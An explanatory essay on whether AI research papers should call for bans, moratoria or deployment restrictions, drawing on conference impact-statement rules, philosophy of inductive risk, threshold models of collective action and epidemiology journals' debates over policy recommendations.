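# Calls for bans and deployment restrictions in AI research papers

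## What counts as a call for restriction, and where AI papers make one

A call for restriction is a request in a research paper that others ban a technology, suspend it, or use it only under stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, the technology is sometimes one the researchers have just built. Researchers disagree about whether such calls belong in papers. Some want them to be normal practice. Others want papers to report findings without policy recommendations, or would leave the decision to a collective body such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference.

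An invented example helps to fix the terms. A team trains a model that detects early Parkinson's disease from one minute of recorded speech, and on the test recordings the model is right nine times in ten. The authors describe the method and the results. In the last paragraph they ask that nobody deploy the model, because an employer or an insurer could run it on any phone call without the speaker's knowledge. They could word the request in several ways:

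- "Nobody should deploy this model" is a ban, a prohibition with no planned end.
- "Nobody should deploy this model until the law forbids covert health screening" is a moratorium, a temporary halt that ends on a date or once a stated condition holds.
- "Only neurologists should use this model, and only with the patient's consent" is a deployment restriction, a limit on who may use a technology, where or for what, while research on it continues.
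- "Laboratories should stop training models of this kind for now" is a research pause, a halt to the research itself. It covers laboratories that never meant to release anything.

"Ban" and "moratorium" describe how long a prohibition lasts, while "deployment restriction" and "research pause" describe what it covers, so one call can use a term of each kind. For example, a two-year moratorium on deployment would still let a team test whether its speech model fails on some accents, but a research pause would stop that work too.

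Authors can also state an implication, which is what a finding means for policy, without making a recommendation, which is what someone should do. "Insurers could use this model to screen applicants" is an implication, while "Insurers should not use this model on applicants" is a recommendation. Only a recommendation can be a call for restriction. *Reporting health services research to a broader public* (Gerrits, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction for research on health care. It compared 43 papers from Dutch institutions with 156 news items, web pages, magazine articles and other public write-ups of the same work. Of the 156 write-ups, 21 added a recommendation for policy or practice that was not in the paper. When the paper's first author wrote the public version, 21 of 43 write-ups departed from the paper in some way, compared with 54 of 84 when no author took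 part, but the sample was too small to separate this difference from chance. The study is small and comes from outside computing, but it gives AI researchers some reason to doubt that leaving a recommendation out of a paper will keep one out of public write-ups.

### Position papers, open letters and withholding

In a position paper, authors argue for a view instead of reporting new results, and peer reviewers assess the argument. Some position papers include calls for restrictions on AI, but many do not. For example, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won an award at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for a position paper on how methods for making AI models safe can also serve censors. *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an account of the work by their university, LMU Munich, lists better tests for detecting censorship and a more diverse range of AI systems as remedies,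 but not a ban.

An open letter is a signed public appeal made outside peer review, and its signatories may have had no part in the work they object to. In 2020 researchers pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper whose authors claimed to "predict criminality" with facial recognition, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). Those critics were outsiders trying to stop publication, whereas the Parkinson's team is publishing its own results and objects to a use of them.

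Withholding means keeping back a method, code, data or a model to prevent misuse. Authors do this themselves, whereas a call is a request to other people, and either can occur without the other. The Parkinson's team could release its code and still ask that nobody deploy the model, or it could keep the trained model private without making any request.

### How conferences came to ask about harm

In 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven co-authors published a proposal, *It's Time to Do Something*, on an Association for Computing Machinery blog. They wanted to change peer review so that computer scientists would have to consider the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) identifies two goals in the proposal: to make impacts more transparent to the research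 community, and to encourage reflection and research on ways of reducing harm. Either a call for restriction or a technical fix would fit the second goal.

NeurIPS adopted a similar requirement for its 2020 conference. Every paper had to include an impact statement, a section on the work's likely effects on society, and the organisers asked for "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count toward the page limit. Authors whose work was theoretical could write that they foresaw no societal consequence.

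The organisers were less clear about whether the statement could affect a paper's acceptance. They promised in their FAQ that no paper would be rejected solely because of it, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject submissions on ethical grounds. According to the programme chairs, about 9% of submissions omitted the section, and most of the others had one of about 100 words. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. Respondents regarded the statement as a "burden", and the majority had spent less than two hours on it.

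The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wanted every AI conference and journal to adopt the requirement, but warned in the same report that a statement could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Its staff wanted researchers to think about impacts before starting a project. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the 2020 statements that most authors had probably written them near the end of their projects. This was partly because the organisers announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced.

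A 2021 checklist has since replaced the compulsory section. In its 2025 guidance, NeurIPS told authors that they need not include a broader impacts section, but should still consider potential negative effects and could discuss them anywhere in the paper. One checklist question is whether the paper covers both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer yes, no or "N/A" and justify their answer in one or two sentences.

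NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist, but an answer of "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the instructions reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026). Authors must therefore answer the question about harm, but they can generally answer that they have not discussed it. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), for example, answers "N/A" and explains that it discusses benefits but no negative impacts or misuse, since its method is itself a tool for understanding neural networks.

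Other NeurIPS rules encourage candour without asking for recommendations. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics covers the societal and environmental impact of submitted research. NeurIPS told reviewers for the 2026 track on evaluations and datasets to reward rather than punish authors for being open about potential negative impact.

ICML still requires a separate statement. For 2026, it asked authors to put the statement at the end of the paper, before the references and outside the eight-page limit. The organisers also supplied a text for papers that raise only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning. Authors may copy it word for word, including the line that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee, whose members can comment on it but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the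 programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

ICML's *Research Ethics* comes closer to inviting a call for restriction. It strongly encourages authors to propose ways to reduce the risks they identify, where feasible. For applications directly connected to human rights, such as weapons, authors "may also suggest reasonable recommendations" if these are appropriate and within the scope of the work. The Parkinson's team could probably include its request in an ICML impact statement under this rule, though it would not have to. A reviewer could still dispute whether advice to insurers falls within the scope of a paper on speech analysis.

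### The separate track for arguments

Both conferences also accept position papers, in a track with its own reviewing criteria. Position papers, as NeurIPS defined them for 2026, "argue for a viewpoint or perspective about what should be done". Authors must be able to sum up the central claim in less than three sentences, and the organisers state that an urgent or important cause does not excuse weak argument. One of their made-up examples of a good title is "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning", which is, joke aside, a request to halt research. When NeurIPS (2026) announced the year's changes to the track, it named "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" among the positions it would welcome. (Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks on their own.)

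ICML's criteria are more specific about action. For 2026, ICML encouraged a "Call to Action" section and told reviewers to judge whether the paper made clear who should take which steps. The organisers listed regulation of machine learning among the possible topics, including licensing and monitoring after deployment. They required authors to describe and answer at least one credible opposing view, which NeurIPS only encouraged. ICML reviewers need not agree with the paper's position. ICML waives its usual impact statement, and NeurIPS waives its usual checklist, which covers impact.

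But a team with a working system cannot simply move its paper to this track. NeurIPS may reject a position paper that clearly meets the criteria for another track, and ICML discourages "technical papers that have a minor persuasive element". The Parkinson's team would have to either keep its request in the research paper, where reviewers mainly judge the speech model, or write a second paper defending the restriction, with opposing views and its own evidence.

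The second paper would also reach readers more slowly. Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a public server for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. In 2025 arXiv's computer science section began rejecting position papers and review articles unless authors could prove that a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Moderators were receiving large numbers of such articles, many of them AI-generated. The Decoder reported that arXiv did not consider the change a new rule, because position papers had never been an official content type and moderators had accepted them at their discretion.

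Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, can still be posted before review. A call for restriction inside a research paper can therefore become public as soon as the moderators approve the paper, while a standalone argument for the same restriction has to wait for a conference's decision. At NeurIPS in 2026, that wait lasted from the 6 May deadline to the 24 September decisions.

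arXiv does set some limits on what authors may include. In *Policies for specific content types*, it lists opinion pieces and information about political causes among the things it typically does not accept. It also tells authors to leave extraneous personal or political statements out of their submissions. A request that follows from the results is hard to describe as extraneous, but a long passage on what parliaments should do might be, and the moderators would decide.

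### What authors wrote in 2020

The 2020 NeurIPS impact statements offer a baseline for how often authors recommend anything when a conference asks them about harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues took the 1,899 papers in that year's pre-proceedings and put them in random order. The first author read them in that order and grouped passages from each statement into themes, revising the themes as new passages came in. All three authors met periodically to discuss the groupings. They stopped at 300 statements, when new ones were adding little, and then went back over all 300 to count the main themes.

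Most authors described impacts without making recommendations. Some mentioned only benefits, while others added a brief caveat at the end. One team noted that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities" (reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error), but made no recommendation about that risk.

Of the 300 statements, 72 (24%) contained a recommendation and indicated, openly or by implication, who might be responsible for acting on it. These were practitioners, system designers and companies; policymakers; and researchers, sometimes including the authors themselves. Another 22 statements (7.3%) contained a recommendation without assigning responsibility. Nanayakkara and colleagues give no overall total, but if the two groups do not overlap, 94 statements (31%) contained a recommendation.

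Given the size of the random sample, the 24% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The judgement of what counted as a recommendation was largely one reader's, and the study did not measure how far a second reader would have agreed. The authors were also responding to a new requirement with little official guidance, so the figure may not apply well to researchers who have since grown used to such questions.

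The most common recommendations, found in 62 statements, were about using AI safely or effectively. Authors advised practitioners to check whether a model's assumptions were realistic for the task or, in personalised medicine, to have a person check its output. One team recommended running its model locally to protect privacy. Such advice is close to a deployment restriction, but it becomes one only if the authors add that nobody should use the system without following it. A few teams discussed legal regulation. One raised the possible need to regulate deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or videos), and another welcomed efforts to regulate machine learning in ways that respect privacy.

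None of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues describe contains a request that nobody deploy the authors' own system. But they had no category for such requests, so the 62 statements on safe use could include one that was not counted separately. Even if none of the 300 sampled statements contained one, as many as 1% of the 1,899 papers, about 19, still could. Such requests were probably rare at NeurIPS in 2020, but the study does not support a firmer conclusion.

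Newer counts of the same kind are hard to find. The closest recent work, *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026), audited 191 publicly accessible position papers submitted in 2025, both accepted and rejected. A language model classified each paper by its main claim, and a human reader who did not see the model's labels agreed with 81% of them. Of the 191 papers, 143 (75%) proposed changes to an existing practice, typically a benchmark or evaluation method, and 33 (17%) called for the field to take up a new direction or commitment. A demand to stop deploying a technology could fall into either group, and the audit did not count such demands separately.

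## The case for making such calls normal

Researchers who want calls for restriction to become normal can make four arguments. Authors often understand a system's failures before anyone else. They already write freely about the social benefits of their work, so saying nothing about restrictions is not neutral. When they accept a result as solid, they have already judged how bad a mistake would be. And each person who speaks out makes it easier for others to do the same.

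This case draws on two works about research papers, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) and Jackson and Scott's *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (2026). Neither advises authors to call for bans. The argument about mistakes comes from philosophers who wrote about science in general, and the argument about the downsides of speaking uses a sociologist's model of riots. Some people on an internet forum have urged AI researchers to call for a ban, but they mean public statements of any kind.

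### What authors know first

The team behind the Parkinson's model can foresee a failure that its users might miss. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, both for patients and for healthy speakers, and an insurer runs it on 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom have the disease. The model flags 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the 990 healthy applicants, so 99 of the 108 flags are false alarms. The team can work this out before publishing, but an insurer who has read only that the model is 90% accurate may expect 90% of the flags to be right.

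Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, makes the general point that researchers "remain the leading experts on their own work". They know its limitations and can intervene early. A team that overlooks a risk may have to withdraw or change its work later, when that is harder.

But researchers who know how a system fails may not know what people will do with it. The same white paper acknowledges that many researchers feel ill-equipped to predict consequences, and that predicting indirect effects takes expertise from many fields. The Parkinson's team can calculate how often its model would raise false alarms, but it may not know whether the law already forbids insurers to screen callers. Its expertise is a good basis for saying "Do not use this model on people without symptoms", but a weaker one for demanding new insurance law.

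Jackson and Scott argue that the people best placed to predict a technology's misuse also have the strongest incentive not to predict it. If they are right, few researchers will include warnings in their papers just because they have the expertise and are allowed to. Researchers would need to be expected to include them.

### The benefits that authors already promise

Jackson and Scott, who teach computer science at Colorado College, coined "sidepromising" for a habit they see in their field. Researchers develop a harmful technology, present it favorably by pointing to hypothetical future benefits, and play down or ignore the harms. In their study, which is a work in progress, they say they do not accuse colleagues of deliberate deception. They blame incentives, because researchers need the approval of peers, who value social progress, and money from funders, which are often military.

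Their main example is search and rescue. They found the phrase in 155 publications from the past 20 years of one leading robotics conference, and in roughly 192 from a conference on human-robot interaction. Much of the work deals only with searching, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone hiding from soldiers. One set of training images for rescue drones includes people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. Other projects have little to do with rescue, such as a robot that can roll up stairs but has no evident use in a disaster.

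In machine learning, Jackson and Scott point to image generation. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential method for making synthetic images, did not mention social impacts, and neither did a 2020 follow-up. A later paper on latent diffusion, a newer method, briefly raised the harm that fake images do to women, but said it was "not clear" how much this kind of model contributed compared with others. Jackson and Scott see a pattern: early authors do not anticipate the harm, and later ones regard their own contribution as too small to matter.

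The counts show that rescue is a common justification, but not how often authors leave out the harms. Jackson and Scott searched for a phrase, and they acknowledge that some of the papers mention it only in passing. They do not say how many of the papers also discuss surveillance or weapons. They chose their examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples cannot show how widespread it is.

Still, the argument about neutrality does not depend on exact numbers. A reviewer who accepts "This drone will help find earthquake survivors" has accepted a forecast about use, and so cannot consistently strike out "This drone will help police track protesters" as speculative. The same argument extends to recommendations. If authors may advise hospitals to use a speech model, it is hard to see why they may not advise insurers against it.

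Editors could also restore the balance by cutting the promises, and most of Jackson and Scott's proposals would help do this. They want conferences to tell reviewers not to take hypothetical benefits at face value. They also suggest that publishers could give authors a deadline, such as eight years, to cite evidence that a promised use had come about. If the authors could not, the publisher would remove the promise or add a sentence saying that it had not come true. Jackson and Scott also propose a new type of review article that checks old predictions against what happened, and they want reviewers to use the NeurIPS checklist questions about harm as criteria.

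None of these measures requires authors to ask for a restriction. The closest precedent Jackson and Scott mention is "No Justice, No Robots", a 2020 campaign in which over 100 roboticists pledged to refuse research collaborations with police and immigration agencies, but the pledge restricted only the signatories' own work.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known version of the argument is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

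1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make ethical judgments as scientists.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would want more certainty about the drug. Statisticians also choose how much certainty to require when they set a significance level. At the common 5% level, they accept that when no effect exists, about one test in twenty will still suggest one, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 5% to 1%.

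Philosophers before Rudner had pointed out that scientists use values to choose their topics. Their opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner's argument is harder to answer this way because the judgment he describes is part of testing a claim.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor must decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will then be wrong for one of them.

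Jeffrey used the example of a skater at the edge of a frozen lake to show how a decision-maker can combine a probability with the stakes. Suppose the odds are four to one that the ice will hold, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. The skater multiplies each outcome's value by its share of the odds and adds the results to get 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so it is rational to try the ice. If a soaking were five times as bad, the sum would be 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1, and the skater should stay off even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

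On Jeffrey's view, the Parkinson's team should publish its error rates and stop there. A neurologist deciding whether to order a brain scan can tolerate more false alarms than an insurer should when deciding whether to refuse a policy.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that the probability has that value. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. He acknowledged that his own position needed a satisfactory theory of probability, would be difficult to put into practice, and did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state physical laws without attaching probabilities to them. He conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but he did not think they vindicated Rudner's.

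In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gave a stronger answer to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists make choices with inductive risk long before they have a probability to report. Douglas's main case was a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The 1990 review was done at the paper industry's request by seven pathologists, who disagreed on how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

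A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then protect the public too little. Calling them all malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists usually helps, but this was not fully possible in this study because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning.

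A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year experiment with 200 rats cost about $3 million. Douglas told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news service, that in many papers on dioxin, scientists justified their choices by citing a concern about too much or too little regulation.

Machine learning researchers make similar choices. The Parkinson's team has to decide how to label a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, whether to discard noisy recordings, and above what score the model reports the disease. A lower cut-off finds more patients but also frightens more healthy people with false positives. The error rates in the paper depend on all of these decisions, so a reader who sees only the error rates is relying on the team's judgments without knowing what they were.

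Douglas also argued that Jeffrey overlooked the authority of scientists. When a scientist affirms something, other people act on it, and they may suffer if it is wrong. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion on the ground that people who advise governments must communicate their results in a particular form. For example, an official may need to hear "safe" or "unsafe", and someone has to decide which word fits a probability of 93%. That argument does not automatically apply to research papers.

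None of this permits authors to distort their findings. Douglas, following Hempel, held that values help decide how much evidence is enough but have no direct place in the argument for what is true. A team that dislikes insurers, for example, cannot justify reporting a lower accuracy than it found to deter them.

Inductive risk therefore undermines the idea that authors can report only the facts and leave every judgment about harm to others, but it does not by itself show that they should recommend a restriction. The Parkinson's team could meet Douglas's demands by explaining which errors it tried hardest to avoid, and why. To justify a restriction, the team would also have to weigh the harm prevented against the benefits lost.

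Jeffrey's vaccine example is also a reason to prefer restrictions on particular uses to blanket bans. "Nobody should deploy this model" applies equally to the neurologist and the insurer, although the stakes differ. Jeffrey allowed that, instead of reporting probabilities, a scientist could make a separate decision for each use. A restriction that allows neurologists to use the model but bars insurers from using it comes close to that.

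### How a norm lowers the cost of speaking

Authors may agree with all of this and still say nothing. According to Partnership on AI, they may fear losing funding, having a paper rejected on ethical grounds, being overtaken by a rival during a long review, or facing a public backlash. However often these things happen, the fear of them can be enough to keep people silent. If many authors made such calls, each author would stand out less.

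*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies decisions in which a person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have made the same choice. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter wrote mostly about riots, but he listed strikes, voting and the spread of inventions as other uses. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with tenure. Similarly, doctoral students may have higher thresholds than professors for calling for a restriction.

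Suppose 100 researchers would all like to call for a restriction on some technology, but each will speak only after a certain number of others have. That number is 0 for the first researcher, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99. The first speaks, which is enough for the second. Two people have now spoken, so the third joins them, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. Only one of the 100 would speak, even though the opinions in the two groups are almost identical.

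The rule is simple to state in general. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds written as shares of the group, and let r(t) be the share who have spoken by round t. The share who have spoken one round later is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the second group, this is true at 1%, where the process stops. It is also true at 100%: if everyone were already speaking, each person would see 99 others, and that would be enough for all of them. The group could sustain universal speech but cannot get there from silence.

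A norm could close the gap. Suppose a conference made calls for restriction a little more acceptable, so that every threshold above 0 in the second group fell by one. The two researchers with a threshold of 2 would then speak after just one other person had, the rest would follow, and all 100 would speak. In this model, a small change in what authors expect from their colleagues can greatly change how many speak.

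The norm could also have almost no effect. Granovetter tried a more realistic pattern, with most thresholds near an average of 25 and fewer far from it. When the thresholds were close together, only about six people out of 100 acted. When he kept the same average but spread the thresholds slightly beyond a critical point, the number jumped to nearly 100. A norm that moves thresholds without starting this kind of chain would produce only a few more calls.

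Granovetter noted several limits of the simple model. It does not explain where thresholds come from. It also treats everyone as strangers who can all see one another, although a friend's example may count for more than a stranger's. When he added friendships to a computer simulation of the first group, the most common result in most versions was that only one person acted. Chance also affects the outcome. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half of them will end with one person acting or none. Two research fields with the same opinions could therefore develop opposite habits.

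The model's other omissions matter more for research papers. A person in the model either acts or does not, but authors can choose between a ban, a moratorium and a narrow condition on use. In the model, opponents do not organise and readers do not tire as the number of calls grows. Nothing in it depends on whether a call is right, so a chain reaction could spread a poorly supported demand as easily as a good one. The thresholds are invented, so the example illustrates what could happen among AI researchers but is not a prediction.

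Requests that nobody deploy the authors' own system were probably rare in the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements. Under the model, however, their rarity is weak evidence of how many authors would have liked to make one. Granovetter warned against inferring individual attitudes from a group's behaviour. His warning would also apply if most papers contained a call, since some authors might only be following the others.

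### What Partnership on AI recommends

Partnership on AI wants a similar change in expectations, although it focuses on discussing harm rather than making demands. One of its six recommendations is to "normalize discussion about the downstream consequences of research". It suggests that researchers hold seminars on how their work might affect society and ask colleagues and managers what they foresee. It also says authors should reflect on consequences in every paper, even if the conference does not require it. A small advance may need only a short statement and a reference to a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a major one needs more.

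Another recommendation is for senior researchers to commend people who identify harms. Reviewers should not judge a paper's danger only by the risks its authors admit, because authors would then learn to hide those risks.

The white paper encourages authors to mention remedies where appropriate, such as software that detects manipulated video, but stops short of advising them to call for bans or restrictions. For the riskiest papers, it recommends a separate review by experts from several fields, who could propose withholding some of the work by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

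Partnership on AI also lists ways its advice could go wrong, and several would apply to calls for restriction. Authors might treat the task as a formality, or avoid it by playing down the importance of their work. A detailed account of possible misuse could give ideas to people who want to cause harm. Researchers might feel pressure to pursue only projects with obvious benefits.

### The debate over a public stance

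In a 2025 debate on an internet forum, two writers made the most direct demand for researchers to call for a ban. They addressed people who work at leading AI companies and believe that the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could lead to human extinction. They argued that those who privately prefer a ban should say so publicly, for example in a blog post or on a podcast, even if they stay in their jobs. The prohibition would last at least until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, so it is technically a moratorium, although its supporters call it a ban.

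The writers argued that politicians and the public may take insiders' silence as a sign that the risks are under control, and that colleagues who share the worry may not know how many others do. They also saw a public statement as some evidence that a person joined a company to make AI safer and not for the salary, because it has drawbacks for the person who makes it. They wanted others in the field to praise employees who speak out and to be sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

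One company researcher replied in the comments that a ban was politically unrealistic and that governments would probably carry it out badly. The researcher argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy senior managers, who might then listen less to safety staff on decisions the staff could influence, and that a memo to colleagues might achieve more. Supporters of speaking out answered that a statement can convey how serious the danger is even if no ban follows.

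Another researcher had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now thought it had come too early, because premature calls could use up political support that would be more valuable once the evidence was stronger. A different commenter feared that a norm of speaking out would push people into statements more extreme than their beliefs. But several company employees in the thread said they favoured a pause or a coordinated slowdown, and at least one who opposed both still defended a colleague's freedom to ask for them.

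These arguments apply only partly to research papers. The forum writers wanted a judgment about the whole direction of AI, whereas the Parkinson's team would be asking for limits on one system whose test results appear in the same paper. The worries about managers and exaggeration do apply. Many AI researchers write their papers as company employees, and if reviewers came to expect a call for restriction, some authors would add one they did not believe in, and readers would learn less from the sincere ones.

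In a later post, the forum writers suggested that people reluctant to sign a statement first could promise to sign once a certain number of their peers had. This would solve the problem of Granovetter's second group, because an organiser who held promises from all 100 researchers could see that everyone's condition would be met if they all signed, and could publish the names together. Researchers cannot easily do the same with separate papers, which come out at different times and concern different systems. A conference could come closer by asking every author whether the work should carry a restriction, so that nobody had to raise the subject alone.

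## The case for keeping policy recommendations out of research papers

Other researchers think a paper should report its results and what they imply, but that policy advice belongs elsewhere. Epidemiologists have argued over this for more than thirty years. Much of their work concerns things governments can tax, regulate or ban, so authors often have an obvious recommendation to add.

### The rule at *Epidemiology*

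The dispute centred on the journal *Epidemiology*. Kenneth Rothman, its founding editor, set out the journal's position in a 1993 editorial, which said that authors should leave policy recommendations out of research articles. *Science or advocacy?* (Bann, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the journal allows them in commentaries.

According to the epidemiology lecture *Why epidemiology has not had a larger influence on health policy*, the journal's reason was that making recommendations takes different expertise from doing the research. Someone who can show that a solvent causes cancer may not know what a ban would cost or whether inspectors could enforce it. CECAN, a British centre for policy evaluation, gives a similar warning in *Should academics be expected to change policy?*, saying that academics may think they know how to design a policy, but some relevant factors will always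 lie beyond their knowledge.

Diez-Roux, Benach and Tapia questioned the rule in a letter to the journal, *Should Policy Recommendations Be Excluded from Epidemiologic Research Papers?* (1994). The journal returned to the subject in 2001 with an editorial, "Our policy on policy". The same issue carried *Policy and Science: Should Epidemiologists Comment on the Policy Implications of Their Research?* The subtitle refers to implications, while the rule is about recommendations, and an editor who excluded both would remove much more.

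The *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health* took the opposite course at about the same time. Its editors announced in *The new policy implications box* that authors had a right to spell out what their findings meant for policy. They noted that authors and editors had traditionally been reluctant to do this, and that some journals in the field did not allow it.

The lecturer doubted that policy advice takes a different expertise. Even if it does, the lecturer added, that is only an argument against one format, and epidemiologists can still do research for policymakers and publish it in another. The lecturer's students produce estimates for officials from patchy data and bold assumptions. When examiners object, the lecturer encourages the students to ask them whether they would prefer an official to pull the numbers "out of the air".

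### What a trial leaves out

An editorial in a journal of injury research explores the question with a thought experiment. A car company has designed Device X to prevent deaths in crashes, and researchers randomly assign 400 drivers to the device or a placebo at the moment they crash. The risk of death is 0.075 with the device and 0.15 without it, so the risk ratio (the first divided by the second) is 0.5.

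The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.90. In other words, the results are compatible with a device that prevents 72% of deaths and with one that prevents only 10%. The interval is wide because few people died. With 200 drivers in each group, there would be 15 deaths with the device and 30 without, and the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio would be

√(1/15 − 1/200 + 1/30 − 1/200) = 0.3.

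Multiplying 0.3 by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.8. Dividing 0.5 by 1.8 gives the lower limit, and multiplying 0.5 by 1.8 gives the upper limit.

The draft paper concludes that, if the effect is causal, the device can prevent about half of the driver deaths in such crashes. A colleague then suggests adding a policy recommendation, such as a law requiring the device. The editorial's writer advises against adding one.

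A few more invented figures show how much such a recommendation would have to add to the trial. Suppose the device costs $500 and lasts ten years, and one driver in 5,000 has a crash of this kind each year. Fitting it to 5,000 cars would cost $2.5 million. Over ten years those drivers would have ten such crashes, with 1.5 deaths on average without the device and 0.75 with it. The cost per death averted is therefore $2.5 million divided by 0.75, or about $3.3 million. In general,

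cost per death averted = price ÷ (years of use × crashes per driver per year × risk of death without the device × (1 − risk ratio)).

Across the confidence interval, the estimate ranges from $2.3 million to $16.7 million. This range assumes a 0.15 risk of death without the device, which a trial with 30 deaths in that group also cannot estimate precisely.

Suppose also that a transport ministry will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death. It would require the device at the central estimate, but not if the true risk ratio were 0.90. The device is worth the money only if the ratio is below about 0.83. The trial supplies two of the six numbers behind this decision:

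| Input | Value | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without the device | 0.15 | The trial's authors |
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | The trial's authors |
| Price | $500 | The manufacturer |
| Working life | 10 years | Engineers |
| Crashes of this kind | 1 per 5,000 drivers a year | Traffic authorities |
| Highest acceptable cost per death averted | $10 million | Elected officials |

If these crashes happened to one driver in 20,000 instead, the central estimate would rise to $13.3 million and the ministry should refuse, even though the trial results would be the same. The calculation also leaves out whether drivers with the device would speed more, whether speed cameras would save more lives for the same money, and whether the state should force people to buy safety equipment.

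Policymakers seem to want these other inputs as well. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge hypothetical options with varying features to show which features matter to them. The size of a programme's effect, its context and its feasibility were among the strongest influences on what policymakers recommended. A trial measures the effect but usually provides much less evidence about whether a particular government could carry out the programme.

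The Device X paper could supply the missing figures and the whole calculation. But Phillips, Goodman and Poole (2004) argued in *The need for greater perspective and innovation in epidemiology* that a good recommendation takes far more analysis than fits into a few sentences at the end of a research report. They saw the single paragraph on policy in many papers as a sign that researchers wanted to contribute but had no space left.

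They objected to short policy recommendations, but wanted the same scientists to do more policy work. Very few people or journals specialised in policy analysis, they wrote, so it would probably never be done if health researchers did not take the lead. Their editorial launched a journal that would publish such analysis at full length.

### Four objections and the replies

In *Roles and responsibilities of epidemiologists* (2002), Weed and Mink defended active participation in policymaking against four objections: that epidemiologists lack the expertise, that advocacy harms their objectivity, that their science is too limited to translate into policy, and that taking part exposes them to personal attacks.

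On expertise, they replied that epidemiologists already make policy when they design courses, allocate research money and edit journals, and so have experience with some of the basics of policymaking. This is their weakest reply, because serving on a grants committee teaches people to compare proposals and compromise with colleagues, but not to estimate how many drivers would obey a law. They also wanted graduate schools to change the curriculum to prepare students for policy work, which suggests they thought the existing training fell short.

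Weed and Mink argued that policymaking can make science more objective because it requires researchers to improve their empirical methods as well as use them. In the Device X example, an author who had to advise the ministry would soon notice how wide the interval was and might ask for a larger trial. But an author who has already demanded a law may be reluctant to publish a later trial that undermines it. Keeping the demand out of the paper might spare the author from having to defend a public commitment, although the research would still involve judgments about harm because of inductive risk.

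Device X also illustrates the objection about the limits of the science. Someone has to decide about the device despite the wide interval, and officials who wait for certainty in effect choose to leave cars as they are. The wide interval is a reason to state the uncertainty next to any advice, but it does not show that an official who knows less about the trial would give better advice.

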